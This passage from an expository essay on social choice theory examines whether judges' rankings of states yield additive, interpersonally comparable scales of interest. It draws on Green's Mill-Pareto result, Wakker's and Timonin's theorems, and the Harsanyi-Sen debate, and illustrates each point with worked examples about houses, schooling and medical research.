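Wakker studied rankings of this type on *rank-ordered sets*, which contain only lists in which each level is at least as high as the next. One application is to generalizations of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. A rank-ordered set is not a product set, because we can't combine a low level for the first person with a higher level for the second. So even if interests vary freely in the community as a whole, we still have to work with incomplete sets for these judges.

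Suppose the judge's ranking on such a set is continuous and an improvement for any one person always makes a state better. Wakker proves that, with at least three people, separability within the set is enough to represent the ranking by a sum of numbers, one for each person. With two people, the ranking has to satisfy triple cancellation. Each person's scale has the same unit but its own zero. The only exceptions are lists in which everyone is at the best possible level or everyone is at the worst, where the numbers can be unbounded.

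The proof fits local scales together, as in Chateauneuf and Wakker's theorem on connected sets. It compares distant lists by linking equally good ones through a chain of steps, each changing only two people's levels. Each step brings at least one of those two people to their final level without changing the order, so the chain has no more steps than there are people.

The condition about improvements excludes the minimum, for which gains to better-off people often make no difference. It also excludes the envious judge when *j* is richer. But the curves of equally good states are straight lines in that case, so Chateauneuf and Wakker's conditions hold and we still get a sum.

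Separability follows from Wakker's other assumptions in one case, when there are two levels with nothing in between. Solvability then forces all levels into equal steps, and raising anyone by one step exactly balances lowering anyone else by one step. Separability follows here only because solvability already restricts the judge's priorities so much.

### Joining the regions

A separate sum for each order of people isn't enough to compare states with different orders. *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a general result for combining sums from any collection of such regions into one representation of the whole ranking. This representation need not be a single sum.

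It is also possible for a person to have different scales in different regions. Suppose that a judge ranks states by *x*ᵢ + 2*x*ⱼ if *i* is better off, and by

3√((*x*ᵢ² + *x*ⱼ²)/2)

if *j* is better off. When both are at the same level *t*, both formulas give 3*t*, so they fit together without a jump. But the second formula ranks states in the same way as *x*ᵢ² + *x*ⱼ². On that side, moving *j* from 1 to 2 counts for three times as much as moving *j* from 0 to 1. On the other side, the two moves count equally.

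The regions meet only where *i* and *j* are at the same level, and there the judge's preferences give an order but no distances. To get one scale for *j*, we have to assume that equal steps in one region are also equal in the other.

If all judges have such scales and agree on them, and Green's other assumptions hold within a region, we can apply his theorem to changes inside that region. This excludes changes in who is worse off than whom, which redistributive policies often aim for.

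### Who is worse off?

To use regions, we must know whether *i* or *j* is better off in each state. Wakker takes all levels from one ordered set, since without additional structure "the very definition of rank-ordering would be impossible". Houses don't give us such an order, because the same house can serve two people differently. We therefore need to compare levels between people to know where to look for a sum, although a sum seemed to require comparing only their gains and losses. Taking those levels from the scales we are trying to construct would be circular.

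Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, avoids the circularity by finding the regions from the ranking itself. The Choquet integral is a weighted average whose weights can depend on the order of the numbers being averaged. With two people, it uses one pair of weights when *i* is better off and another when *j* is.

Here is how the ranking can reveal the boundary. Suppose that *i*'s interest depends on floor area and *j*'s on years of schooling, and that a judge gives double weight to whoever is worse off. The judge regards ten square metres per year of schooling as putting them at the same level, but we can observe only the judge's preferences:

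- If *i* has 100 square metres, taking away 20 of them exactly balances raising *j* from 6 to 7 years of schooling.
- If *i* has 100 square metres, taking away only 5 exactly balances raising *j* from 12 to 13 years.

With smaller changes, the exchange rate jumps at 10 years of schooling if *i* has 100 square metres, and at 8 years if *i* has 80. The jump must be where the judge's priorities switch from *j* to *i*. If it occurred only because further schooling does less for *j*, it would be a bend in the scale for schooling, and wouldn't move when *i*'s home changes. So the judge treats 80 square metres as level with 8 years, and 100 with 10.

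Timonin's general method uses two sets of states for each state *z*. In one, *i* is at least as well off as in *z* and *j* is at most as well off. In the other, the roles of *i* and *j* are swapped. His main axiom requires triple cancellation to hold within at least one of these sets. If the weights change and triple cancellation holds within both sets, *z* lies on the boundary, so *i* and *j* are at the same level in *z*.

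What we can learn about interests then depends on how separability fails:

| Judge's rule for two people | Scale for each person | Levels of *i* and *j* |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with the same weights everywhere | Interval, with a common unit | Not comparable |
| Both people always count, but the weights depend on who is worse off | Interval, with a common unit and zero | Comparable |
| Minimum | Ordinal | Comparable |

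With an ordinary sum, we can choose the zero of *j*'s scale freely. But if the weights depend on who is worse off, changing that zero would move the boundary where the weights change. A judge who violates separability in this way therefore reveals more about how people's levels compare than one who satisfies it.

These results require several assumptions. Timonin assumes a full product set, so each person's interest must again be able to vary freely. Comparisons of gains must be the same in both regions, and must stay the same when we translate one person's levels into the other's. Finally, if the judge strictly prefers one of *j*'s levels to another while *i*'s stays fixed, the judge must never have the opposite preference at a different level of *i*. This last condition allows the minimum, which produces indifference but no reversals, and excludes the envious judge.

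*Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* extends the method to more people by testing each pair while holding everyone else's level fixed. The results for different pairs must not form a cycle, in which *i* is above *j*, *j* above *k*, and *k* above *i*. We can compare two people's levels only if a chain of failures of triple cancellation connects them. For example, if a judge adds the minimum interest in one household to the minimum in another, we can compare levels within each household but not between them. The proof also assumes at least two states in which everyone in a connected group is at the same level. Otherwise the worst level for one person might be higher than the best for another, and the weights would not be unique.

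Green's example of three people shows how much these comparisons depend on the judge. Person 1 judges outcomes by the minimum of *x*₁/2, *x*₂ and *x*₃, so the method treats 10 for person 1 as equal to 5 for person 2. But under person 2's preferences, 10 for person 2 is equal to 5 for person 1. These can't both be facts about whose interest is better served. Timonin's method avoids the circle for each judge separately, but different judges can order people differently and so get different regions.

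### Non-separable concern or a badly described interest

If a judge's trade-offs between some people depend on how others fare, it may be because the judge's concern isn't separable. But we may also have described people's interests badly. Suppose that being poorer than someone else is itself bad for a person, so that each person's interest is their wealth minus half the amount by which the other is richer. Let *i* rank states by *i*'s interest plus a quarter of *j*'s:

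| | *i*'s interest | *j*'s interest | *i* ranks states by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *j* is poorer | *w*ᵢ | 1.5*w*ⱼ − 0.5*w*ᵢ | 0.875*w*ᵢ + 0.375*w*ⱼ |
| *j* is richer | 1.5*w*ᵢ − 0.5*w*ⱼ | *w*ⱼ | 1.5*w*ᵢ − 0.25*w*ⱼ |

As in Green's case of envy, *i* wants *j* to gain when *j* is poorer and to lose when *j* is richer. But here *i*'s preferences are a sum of interests and satisfy separability. If wealth can't be negative, we lose free variation instead of separability, as with relative income. The combinations of interests that remain possible still satisfy the weaker conditions for a sum.

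We can't accept every redescription that saves separability. If we counted every dislike as harm to a person's interest, Mill's test would become a reformulation of Pareto's, as Green points out. So we need evidence from outside *i*'s preferences. For example, we can check whether the index of facts that measures *i*'s interest changes when *j* gets richer. If *j*'s wealth drives up *i*'s rent, *i*'s interest depends on *j*'s wealth. If *i*'s situation stays the same in every respect that the index covers, the new description has no support, and envy is the better explanation.

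The preferences of a third person, *k*, who cares about both *i* and *j* can help too. If *j*'s wealth harms *i*, *k* should count this against it, whereas *i*'s envy alone gives *k* no reason to. But *k*'s preferences may not settle the matter. If *k* adds up the two redescribed interests, *k* ranks states by

*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ − ½|*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ|.

A second judge could think that only a person's own wealth matters to their interest, but give the poorer person three times as much weight as the richer. This judge would have exactly the same ranking as the first. To distinguish them, we could look at states in which *i* and *j* live so far apart that neither's wealth affects the other's life. Only the second judge should still give extra weight to the poorer person in those states.

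A description of people's interests can also leave something out. Suppose we describe interests by people's houses, and *k*'s palace blocks the light in *i*'s cottage. The judge's trade-offs between *i* and *j* then seem to depend on *k*'s level. We can test whether the description is incomplete by moving the palace to another street. Everyone still has the same kind of house, so if the judge's preferences change, the list of houses omits something the judge cares about.

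When judges disagree about what interests consist of, each may still have separable preferences, but steps in *j*'s interest that are equal for one judge are unequal for another, however everyone else fares. Green's examples are disagreements over how much schools should emphasize reading and arithmetic compared with critical thinking and the arts, and over whether medical research should focus on rare diseases that strike early in life or common diseases of older people. A more detailed description of *j*'s situation may not help, because the judges may accept the same facts and still weigh them differently. Green says it is "not at all clear" whether his results extend to such cases.

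## Whether the numbers compare one person's interest with another's

When every judge's concern is separable, each judge's preferences yield a sum with one term per person. Such sums can support claims of three different strengths:

- **One judge's trade-offs.** Judge *i* would accept a particular loss for *k* to bring about a particular gain for *j*.
- **Agreement about one person's gains.** All judges consider *j*'s move from a hovel to a cottage three times as large as *j*'s move from a mansion to a palace.
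- **A shared rate between people.** All judges would accept the same losses for *k* to bring about the same gains for *j*.

The additive representation establishes the first claim for each judge separately. Green's theorem about Mill and Pareto needs the second claim, which he has to assume, but it doesn't need the third.

### What Green's judges agree about

Green calls his assumption *interest cardinality*. It concerns two judges, *h* and *i*, who both care about *j*, and two possible gains for *j*. Suppose that for *h*, the first gain does no more than make up for a certain loss to other people, while the second at least makes up for it. Then *h* treats the second gain as at least as large as the first. The assumption requires *i* to do so too, so in *i*'s view the second gain must make up for any loss that the first does.

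Here is an example with houses:

| Judge | Loss to others | Worth it for *j*'s move from mansion to palace? | Worth it for *j*'s move from hovel to cottage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | *h* moves from a mansion to a cottage | no | yes |
| *i* | *k* moves from a cottage to a hovel | yes | must be yes |

The two judges consider different losses, and the assumption doesn't say how these losses compare. Perhaps *i* would sacrifice far more for *j* than *h* would. As long as they put *j*'s gains in the same order, they satisfy the assumption. It therefore secures the second claim but not the third. Green says explicitly that he is not asserting "any objective basis for making interpersonal comparisons of either preferences or interests". (The formula as printed has *x*ⱼ in one place where it should have *x*ₕ.)

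The formula allows *h* and *i* to be the same judge. In that case it becomes triple cancellation, with *j*'s gains on one side and everyone else's losses on the other. So Green's assumptions together include triple cancellation, and they exclude the judge on the two arms whom double cancellation alone could not exclude.

Green also offers a variant, based on preferences, for readers who doubt that people agree about interests. He credits Arthur Robson with two reasons for it: what people prefer is often more obvious than what is good for them, and anyone who accepts expected utility theory already accepts one interval scale for preferences. In the variant, judges must agree about differences in how much *j* likes various states. Each judge weighs these differences against changes in the judge's own interest and in how much other people like the state. Green announces a proof that this leads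 to common scales, but then only calls the claim "very plausible". Even with a proof, the variant would again cover only comparisons between gains to the same person.

### Which weights mean something

If the judges agree in Green's sense, we can write each judge's preferences as

*p*ᵢ = the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all people *j* + a constant,

where *v*ⱼ is the common scale for *j*'s interest and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that judge *i* gives it. It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign that *i* cares a great deal about *j*, or that *j* has a lot to gain. But like the weights in Harsanyi's sum, a single weight means nothing until we choose the unit of *v*ⱼ. If we make the unit half as large, all of *j*'s numbers double and every judge's weight on *j* is halved. We can also double all of *i*'s weights at once, since 2*p*ᵢ represents the same preferences as *p*ᵢ.

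| Quantity | If *j*'s unit is half as large | If all of *i*'s weights double |
|---|---|---|
| *a*ᵢⱼ | halves | doubles |
| *a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ᵢₖ | halves | stays the same |
| *a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ₕⱼ | stays the same | doubles |
| (*a*ᵢⱼ / *a*ᵢₖ) / (*a*ₕⱼ / *a*ₕₖ) | stays the same | stays the same |

Only the ratio of ratios in the last row stays the same under both changes. It compares the rates at which *i* and *h* trade *j*'s interest against *k*'s, and it equals 1 if these rates are the same.

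Suppose that both judges use the numbers 0, 3, 4 and 5 for the four kinds of house, for both *j* and *k*. Judge *h* gives *j* and *k* a weight of 1 each, while *i* gives *j* a weight of 2 and *k* a weight of 1. Suppose also that *j* can move from a hovel to a cottage only if *k* moves from a palace to a hovel. For *h*, the gain is 3 and the loss is 5, so *h* opposes the change. For *i*, the gain is 6 and the loss is 5, so *i* favours it. The judges agree on how *j*'s gains compare with one another, and on how *k*'s do, but *i* gives *j*'s gains twice as much weight relative to *k*'s as *h* does.

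Whether *h* or *i* looks impartial depends on the numbers we give *j*'s houses. With the current numbers, *h* looks impartial and *i* seems to favour *j*. But we could just as well give *j*'s houses the numbers 0, 6, 8 and 10. Then *i* has equal weights for *j* and *k*, and *h* has a weight of only ½ for *j*. Now *i* looks impartial and *h* seems to neglect *j*, although the preferences are the same.

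### Partiality or a different estimate

Judge *i* might be willing to give up more for *j* than *h* is because *i* is partial to *j*, which is the obvious explanation if they are sisters. But if neither judge knows *j* or *k* personally, both could be impartial and still differ, because *i* may think that *j*, who is often ill and rarely leaves home, gets twice as much out of any improvement in housing as *h* thinks *j* does. A weight is the judge's estimate of how large a unit of *j*'s interest is, multiplied by how much the judge cares about an interest of that size. We can infer only the product from the judge's preferences over states.

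In Green's community, rates will usually differ because the judges are also the people whose interests are at stake. Suppose *h* gives twice as much weight to *h*'s own interest as to *i*'s, and *i* gives twice as much weight to *i*'s own interest as to *h*'s. The ratio of their rates is then 2 ÷ ½ = 4, and no choice of units makes both look impartial. We could choose units that make them look equally partial to themselves, but only by assuming that they are equally partial. Green has good reason not to require a shared rate, since ordinary selfishness would violate that requirement.

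Even if every judge trades *j*'s interest against *k*'s at the same rate, we can't tell from that whether they have all estimated the two interests correctly or all share a prejudice against *k*.

List (2002) argues more generally that even the strongest possible evidence leaves comparisons between people's utilities underdetermined. He thinks we can still settle them in a way that isn't arbitrary, for example by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable. For interests, we might assume that going without food for a day is an equally large loss for everybody. We could then use this loss to fix the units, and any remaining difference in a judge's weights would be partiality. But the comparison would rest on that assumption, not on the judge's trade-offs.

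We might try to combine the judges' different rates into a single one. In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Roberts (1996) studies how to combine different people's interpersonal comparisons. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences, then under a few mild restrictions the only possible rules are dictatorial. If ratios are meaningful too, the rule has to multiply powers of the numbers. This is possible for judges who satisfy Green's assumption, because they differ only in their rates, which are positive numbers. For rates of 1 and 2, giving both judges equal influence yields √2, or about 1.4. (An ordinary average depends on how we express the rates. It gives 1.5 here, but if we express the rates as *k*'s interest per unit of *j*'s, they are 1 and ½, and their average of ¾ corresponds to a rate of 1.33.) But if *i*'s rate comes from being *j*'s sister, the combined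 rate contains half of her partiality.

### Interest or concern for it

So far we have taken for granted that *v*ⱼ at least measures *j*'s interest, whatever weight a judge then gives it. But as we saw with the judge who adds square roots, the scale can also include priority for the worse off. Suppose that *j* and *k* can each be at level A, B, C or D, and that the judge finds the state in which both are at C exactly as good as the state in which one is at D and the other at B. Two descriptions of this judge fit equally well:

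| | A | B | C | D | Total if both are at C | Total if one is at D and the other at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description of interests | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Second description of interests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

On the first description, the judge ranks states by the sum of the square roots of people's interests, and so will accept a smaller total to benefit the worse-off person. On the second, the judge adds up the interests themselves. Both descriptions imply the same ranking of all states, so conjoint measurement gives the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 in either case.

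In *Lessons from economics*, Broome explains why this theory fits well with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Separability distinguishes prioritarianism from other impartial views that value equality. Valuing equality here means that transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that it doesn't reverse their positions. This condition makes sense only if we can tell when one person's loss equals the other's gain, so it presupposes a measure of well-being. Broome therefore regards the choice of measure as central to whether prioritarianism is credible.

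The same problem affects Green's assumption about agreement. Suppose *h* and *i* agree completely about *j*'s interest, but *h* adds interests while *i* adds their square roots. For *h*, raising *j* from 1 to 3 is twice as large a gain as raising *j* from 0 to 1, but for *i* it is only 0.73 times as large. The judges therefore violate the assumption even though they agree about interests. Green presents it as agreement about the size of gains, but it also requires judges to give the same degree of priority to people who are badly off.

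### The criticism of Harsanyi

Economists and philosophers have argued about this problem for decades in debates over Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a sum of utilities from preferences over lotteries. Sen objected that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity", in a passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). Nothing in the theorem shows that the utilities measure welfare. The economist John Weymark added that even the sum depends on how we choose to represent preferences. If we replace each person's utility with its square, the new numbers represent the same preferences, but social utility is no longer their sum.

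Arrow had made a similar point in 1951. He noted that if we squared a person's utilities, we could describe the same person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of the new numbers. He thought that treating the original scale as a measure of welfare would make the distribution of income depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling". The same objection applies to Green's scales, with the judges' willingness to make sacrifices in place of tastes for gambling.

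If Harsanyi's assumptions hold, *j*'s attitude to risk gives the same scale as the social trade-offs. The two methods then agree on either description in the table above, so using both doesn't tell us which one is right. Suppose *j* finds level C for certain exactly as good as an even chance of B or D. On the first description, C is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 5 on average, so *j* is avoiding risk. On the second, both are worth 2, so *j* is neutral about risk. The first description therefore combines priority for the worse off with avoidance of risk, and the second has neither. Broome, in *General and Personal Good*, describes this connection as part of what Harsanyi's theorem shows.

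Fleurbaey and Mongin try to supply what Sen found missing. They suppose that a classical utilitarian already ranks riskless states by the sum of people's true welfare, and that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a sum of the utilities derived from lotteries represents the same ranking. Two sums that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zeros and a common unit, so the utilities from lotteries measure true welfare. It is enough for the proof, roughly, that the possible lists of welfare levels have a connected interior; they don't have to form a product set.

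Green could make a parallel argument. If even one judge ranks states by a weighted sum of everyone's true interests, conjoint measurement yields the true scales for that judge, and because the judges agree, it yields them for all the others too. But we can't tell from anyone's preferences whether such a judge exists, since the judge in the table may or may not be one.

Other replies appeal to measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified. But he denies that this feature gives us a compelling moral reason to use the resulting numbers. Caradonna and Raines require a common unit, which narrows the choice of numbers but still allows both the utilities from lotteries and their logarithms.

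### Defining gains by how much they matter

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether well-being has a true scale. People can agree about which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the area of a face or the volume. A box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide only if "big" refers to the side. In Greaves's view, "well-being" was probably vague in the same way before decision theory. People largely agreed about which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't settle the ratios between all gains.

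If so, Harsanyi didn't confuse his utilities with some other, well-defined quantity. He could make the word more precise, much as physicists after Einstein had to choose between two meanings of "mass". Greaves also rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's solution, because writing a symbol for true welfare doesn't give it a definite meaning.

Some ways of making the word precise are better than others. If well-being is happiness, for instance, we could count the distinguishable steps between two levels, but there might be many such steps between levels that hardly differ in importance. A scale based on rankings of what is better for someone is at least certain to reflect how much a change matters. On this view, the size of a gain is partly defined by how we weigh it against other things.

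Green could adopt this reply. He uses only the order of the levels on his index of interest, so he is free to define the size of *j*'s gains by the sacrifices that judges would make for them, provided the judges agree. But nobody could then say that two gains are equally large and that one matters more because *j* is worse off to begin with. Prioritarians say this without seeming to contradict themselves. They could be measuring the gains on another, equally legitimate scale, but they would have to explain how to find it.

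One possible method is to apply conjoint measurement within a single life. If the ranking of possible lives is separable across health, housing, education and food, it determines a scale for *j* without reference to sacrifices by other people. We could then compare this scale with a judge's trade-offs to see how much priority the judge gives to the worse off. Greaves mentions the method but doubts that separability is plausible for such a list. Someone who is bedridden, for example, may care more about the size of the house and less about its distance from work.

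The reply is much weaker as a defence of comparisons between people. Even if it is vague how much *j* gains from a cottage, *j* surely doesn't gain more just because the judge is *j*'s sister. Greaves discusses only each person's own scale, and accepts that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights between people.

### Judges whose rates jump

These problems arise for judges who add. Mononen (2025), in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that many other social rankings determine the weights as well as the utilities. Mononen considers a society that has a whole set of possible weights and evaluates each option by the weights that make its total lowest. One example is

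(1 − θ) × the lowest utility + θ × the average utility,

where θ is between 0 and 1. With two people and θ = ½, the worse-off person has a weight of ¾ and the better-off person a weight of ¼. When *j* overtakes *k*, the weight of *j*'s utility relative to *k*'s drops from 3 to ⅓. As in Timonin's method, the drop shows where they are equally well off. If we find two such points, *j*'s gain from the first to the second must equal *k*'s, so we can compare their units.

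For rankings of this type, Mononen assumes that people satisfy expected utility theory and that lotteries allow everyone's utility to vary independently, at least a little. Mononen then proves that the utilities are unique up to a common zero and unit if and only if every redistribution that helps one person and harms another would change social welfare in some situation. In the example, this condition fails only if θ = 1, when society ranks options by the plain average, so Mononen calls utilitarianism a "knife-edge case".

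Green's judges all fall in that borderline case, because separability leaves them with a sum. The method is also hard to use near it. If θ is 0.99, the weights are 0.505 and 0.495, so the relative weight drops only from 1.02 to 0.98 when *j* overtakes *k*.

A jump does not rule out partiality either. It shows where the ranking starts to favour *k* over *j*. If the ranking belongs to a judge who is partial to *j*, this may happen only when *j* is already much better off than *k*, and the method would still count them as equal at that point.

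### Schools and medical research

Green's examples of disagreement are schooling and medical research, and it may be cheapest to provide a single variety of each for everyone. In that case, people who disagree about what matters can't each choose their own.

Suppose a pupil *j* could leave school as a poor reader, as a fluent reader, or as a fluent reader with training in critical thinking and the arts. Judges *h* and *i* agree that each outcome is better than the one before. But *h* would pay a certain tax only for the first improvement, while *i* would pay it only for the second. This violates Green's assumption. *h* may believe that reading contributes more to a good life, or may give priority to pupils who cannot read well. Priority for the worse off can't explain *i*'s choice, so at least one of them probably has an unusual view of how large the gains are.

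Green's theorem doesn't apply to *h* and *i*, but its conclusion can still hold. Suppose the pupil cares only about the pupil's own interest, and *h* and *i* each care about themselves and the pupil but not about each other. No change that passes Mill's test can then lower the pupil's interest. If the pupil is in the group that supports the change, the pupil's interest doesn't fall, because the pupil cares about nothing else. If the pupil is outside the group, the test rules out a fall. If *h* or *i* is outside the group, that person's own interest doesn't fall either, so that person has no reason to object. Every change that passes Mill's test is therefore a Pareto improvement, however much *h* and *i* disagree about the size of the pupil's gains. The example can satisfy all of Green's other assumptions, so agreement between judges is not necessary for his conclusion. His proof requires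 it because he also allows people to care about each other in circles.

In the medical case, judges' choices can mix several kinds of disagreement. Suppose the same money could fund research that gives either one child with a rare disease 60 more years of life or eight older people 10 more years each. A judge who chooses the child passes up 80 years for 60. The judge may think that earlier years add more to a person's interest than later ones, may give priority to people who have lived fewer years, or may be related to the child.

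We can separate some of these explanations by asking whether the judge would sacrifice more to extend *j*'s life from 10 years to 20 than from 70 to 80. The judge's relationship to *j* can't explain a difference, because *j* benefits in both cases. But the judge could still sacrifice more for the earlier years either because they are a larger gain or because someone who would otherwise die at 10 has a stronger claim to a gain of the same size.
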